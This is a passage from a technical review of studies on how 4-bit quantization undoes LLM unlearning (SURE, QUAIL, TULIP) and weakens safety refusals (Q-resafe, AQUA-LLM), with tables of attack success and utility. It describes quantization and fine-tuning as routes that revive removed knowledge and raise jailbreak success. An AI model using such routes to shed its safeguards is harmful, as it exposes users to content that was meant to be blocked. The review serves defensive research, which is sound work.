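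SURE prevents most of the recovery of unlearned knowledge. On knowledge the models were meant to keep, the original model scores 50.5 when quantized to 4 bits, and the SURE models score 4 to 16 points lower. That difference is the accuracy lost to the defence at 4 bits.

MMLU can't measure the wider loss of ability here, because the original model scored only 28.7 at full precision, barely above guessing. The TruthfulQA score of 0.18 is probably a fraction (18%), which is no better than guessing. The same model scored zero on TriviaQA, so it had lost far more than its knowledge of the novels, yet its MMLU score was the highest in the table.

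The news model is more informative because it started at 41.5 on MMLU. At full precision, NPO with SURE scored 33.7 when half of the model's parts could change and 38.6 when only 1% could. The defence lowered the score by 7.8 points in the first case and 2.9 in the second, or 47% and 18% of the original model's margin above guessing. Zhang and colleagues give no 4-bit MMLU score for the original, so readers can't tell how much of any further fall at 4 bits comes from rounding and how much from SURE.

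Other remedies have had less success at 4 bits. QUAIL adds a penalty when the model's outputs on unwanted text stay too close to the original model's. At the setting that Mishra and Mehreen highlight, verbatim memory was 35.0 at 4 bits, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original model. With their best setting it was 24.2, almost the same as the 24.4 they measured without the penalty.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, update only the layers that strongly affect the unwanted material and have little effect on the rest. With their method, Llama-3.2-1B scored 12.4 on verbatim memory at full precision and 24.4 at 4 bits, about the same as SURE's 24.2. Utility fell from 29.0 to 20.4, but they did not test a quantized version of the original model, so rounding alone could explain the drop. Their results also need checking, because most of the methods they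 compare have the same average score on news articles as on novels.

Concentrating the changes alone does not ensure that they survive quantization. *TULIP* (2026) describes a method that edits the model along a single direction. The edit withstood 8-bit quantization but weakened at 4 bits, probably because it was too localized to survive coarse rounding.

### How much quantization weakens refusals

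*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Attack success here means the share of harmful requests the models comply with, because nobody had planted harmful behaviour in them. At full precision, attack success on the standard test was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

The highest figure for Llama with 4-bit AWQ, 42.4%, comes from a harder test that varies how the software chooses each token, so it isn't comparable with the 0.3%. The table gives averages over that test's six settings. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

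| Model | Version | Attack success | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 16-bit | 24.6% | 6.65 | 71.4 |
| Llama | AWQ, 4 bits | 36.4% | 6.51 | 69.4 |
| Llama | AWQ, repaired | 25.0% | 6.52 | 69.6 |
| Gemma | 16-bit | 9.7% | 6.25 | 66.5 |
| Gemma | AWQ, 4 bits | 15.9% | 6.14 | 65.4 |
| Gemma | AWQ, repaired | 10.3% | 6.19 | 66.4 |

Quantization raised attack success on Llama by about 12 points and lowered utility slightly. But attack success on the 8-bit version averaged 34.6%, almost as high as on the 4-bit version. Rounding should do little damage at 8 bits, so another difference in how the original and quantized models were tested may have contributed.

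The repair in this experiment involves no training. It keeps the weights that matter most for refusals at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. At the paper's default setting, which counts 60% of weights as critical, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight, so recovering the refusals gives up some of the saving from quantization.

### Restoring refusals by training

Q-resafe's main version trains the quantized model in four steps:

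1. The software gives the same prompts to the full-precision and quantized models.
2. It labels the full-precision model's answers as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected.
3. It finds the weights with the most influence on refusals, using the size of each weight times its gradient.
4. It trains a LoRA-style update that makes the preferred answers more likely, limits it to those weights, and quantizes it.

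Chen and colleagues compared this with three 4-bit methods that train on data while quantizing. All the quantized models in the next table were trained on harmless conversations.

| Version | Llama: attack success | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Gemma: attack success | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.3% | 6.65 | 71.4 | 9.2% | 6.25 | 66.5 |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 6.40 | 67.2 | 25.3% | 6.12 | 62.7 |
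| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 6.71 | 66.5 | 20.7% | 6.28 | 63.4 |
| QLoRA | 42.5% | 6.44 | 63.9 | 39.1% | 6.15 | 62.4 |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 7.14 | 69.7 | 10.1% | 6.75 | 66.3 |

The repair brings refusals close to their original level, but the study doesn't show that rounding caused the earlier loss. At 8 bits, attack success on Llama was 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7% for the three comparison methods, nearly the same as at 4 bits. Training on conversations probably caused much of the loss. The comparison lacks a full-precision model trained on the same conversations, but Chen and colleagues did include a full-precision control in a separate test with harmful training examples. In that test, attack success reached 80.3% for full-precision Llama and 82% to 96% for the 4-bit models, so most of the loss there came from the data.

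The cause of the change in utility is just as hard to identify. Q-resafe raised Llama's MT-Bench score above the original's, from 6.65 to 7.14, which is more than would be expected from repairing rounding damage alone. In another test, training all the weights instead of 20% of them lowered attack success from 13.9% to 1.6% and raised MT-Bench from 6.6 to 7.3. The preference training therefore seems to improve conversation as well as refusals, and limiting it to fewer weights did not protect utility. Applying the same training to the full-precision model would show how much of the gain is unrelated to quantization, but Chen and colleagues do not report this test.

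*AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025) tested six small models in four versions: original, quantized, fine-tuned, and both quantized and fine-tuned. NF4 quantization raised average attack success from 52% to 78% and lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from about 70% to 67%. After fine-tuning, the 16-bit models averaged 97% to 99% accuracy and the 4-bit ones 95% to 98%, depending on the question set.

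Their fine-tuning taught the models to answer security questions rather than to refuse harmful requests, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy a model loses when its refusals are repaired. After the fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded 76% to 84% of the time against the 16-bit models and 65% to 72% against the 4-bit ones. The team fine-tuned the 4-bit models separately, after quantizing them, so the lower rates may come from differences between the training runs rather than from rounding. They tested each version on at most 100 attack prompts, so each model's rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.
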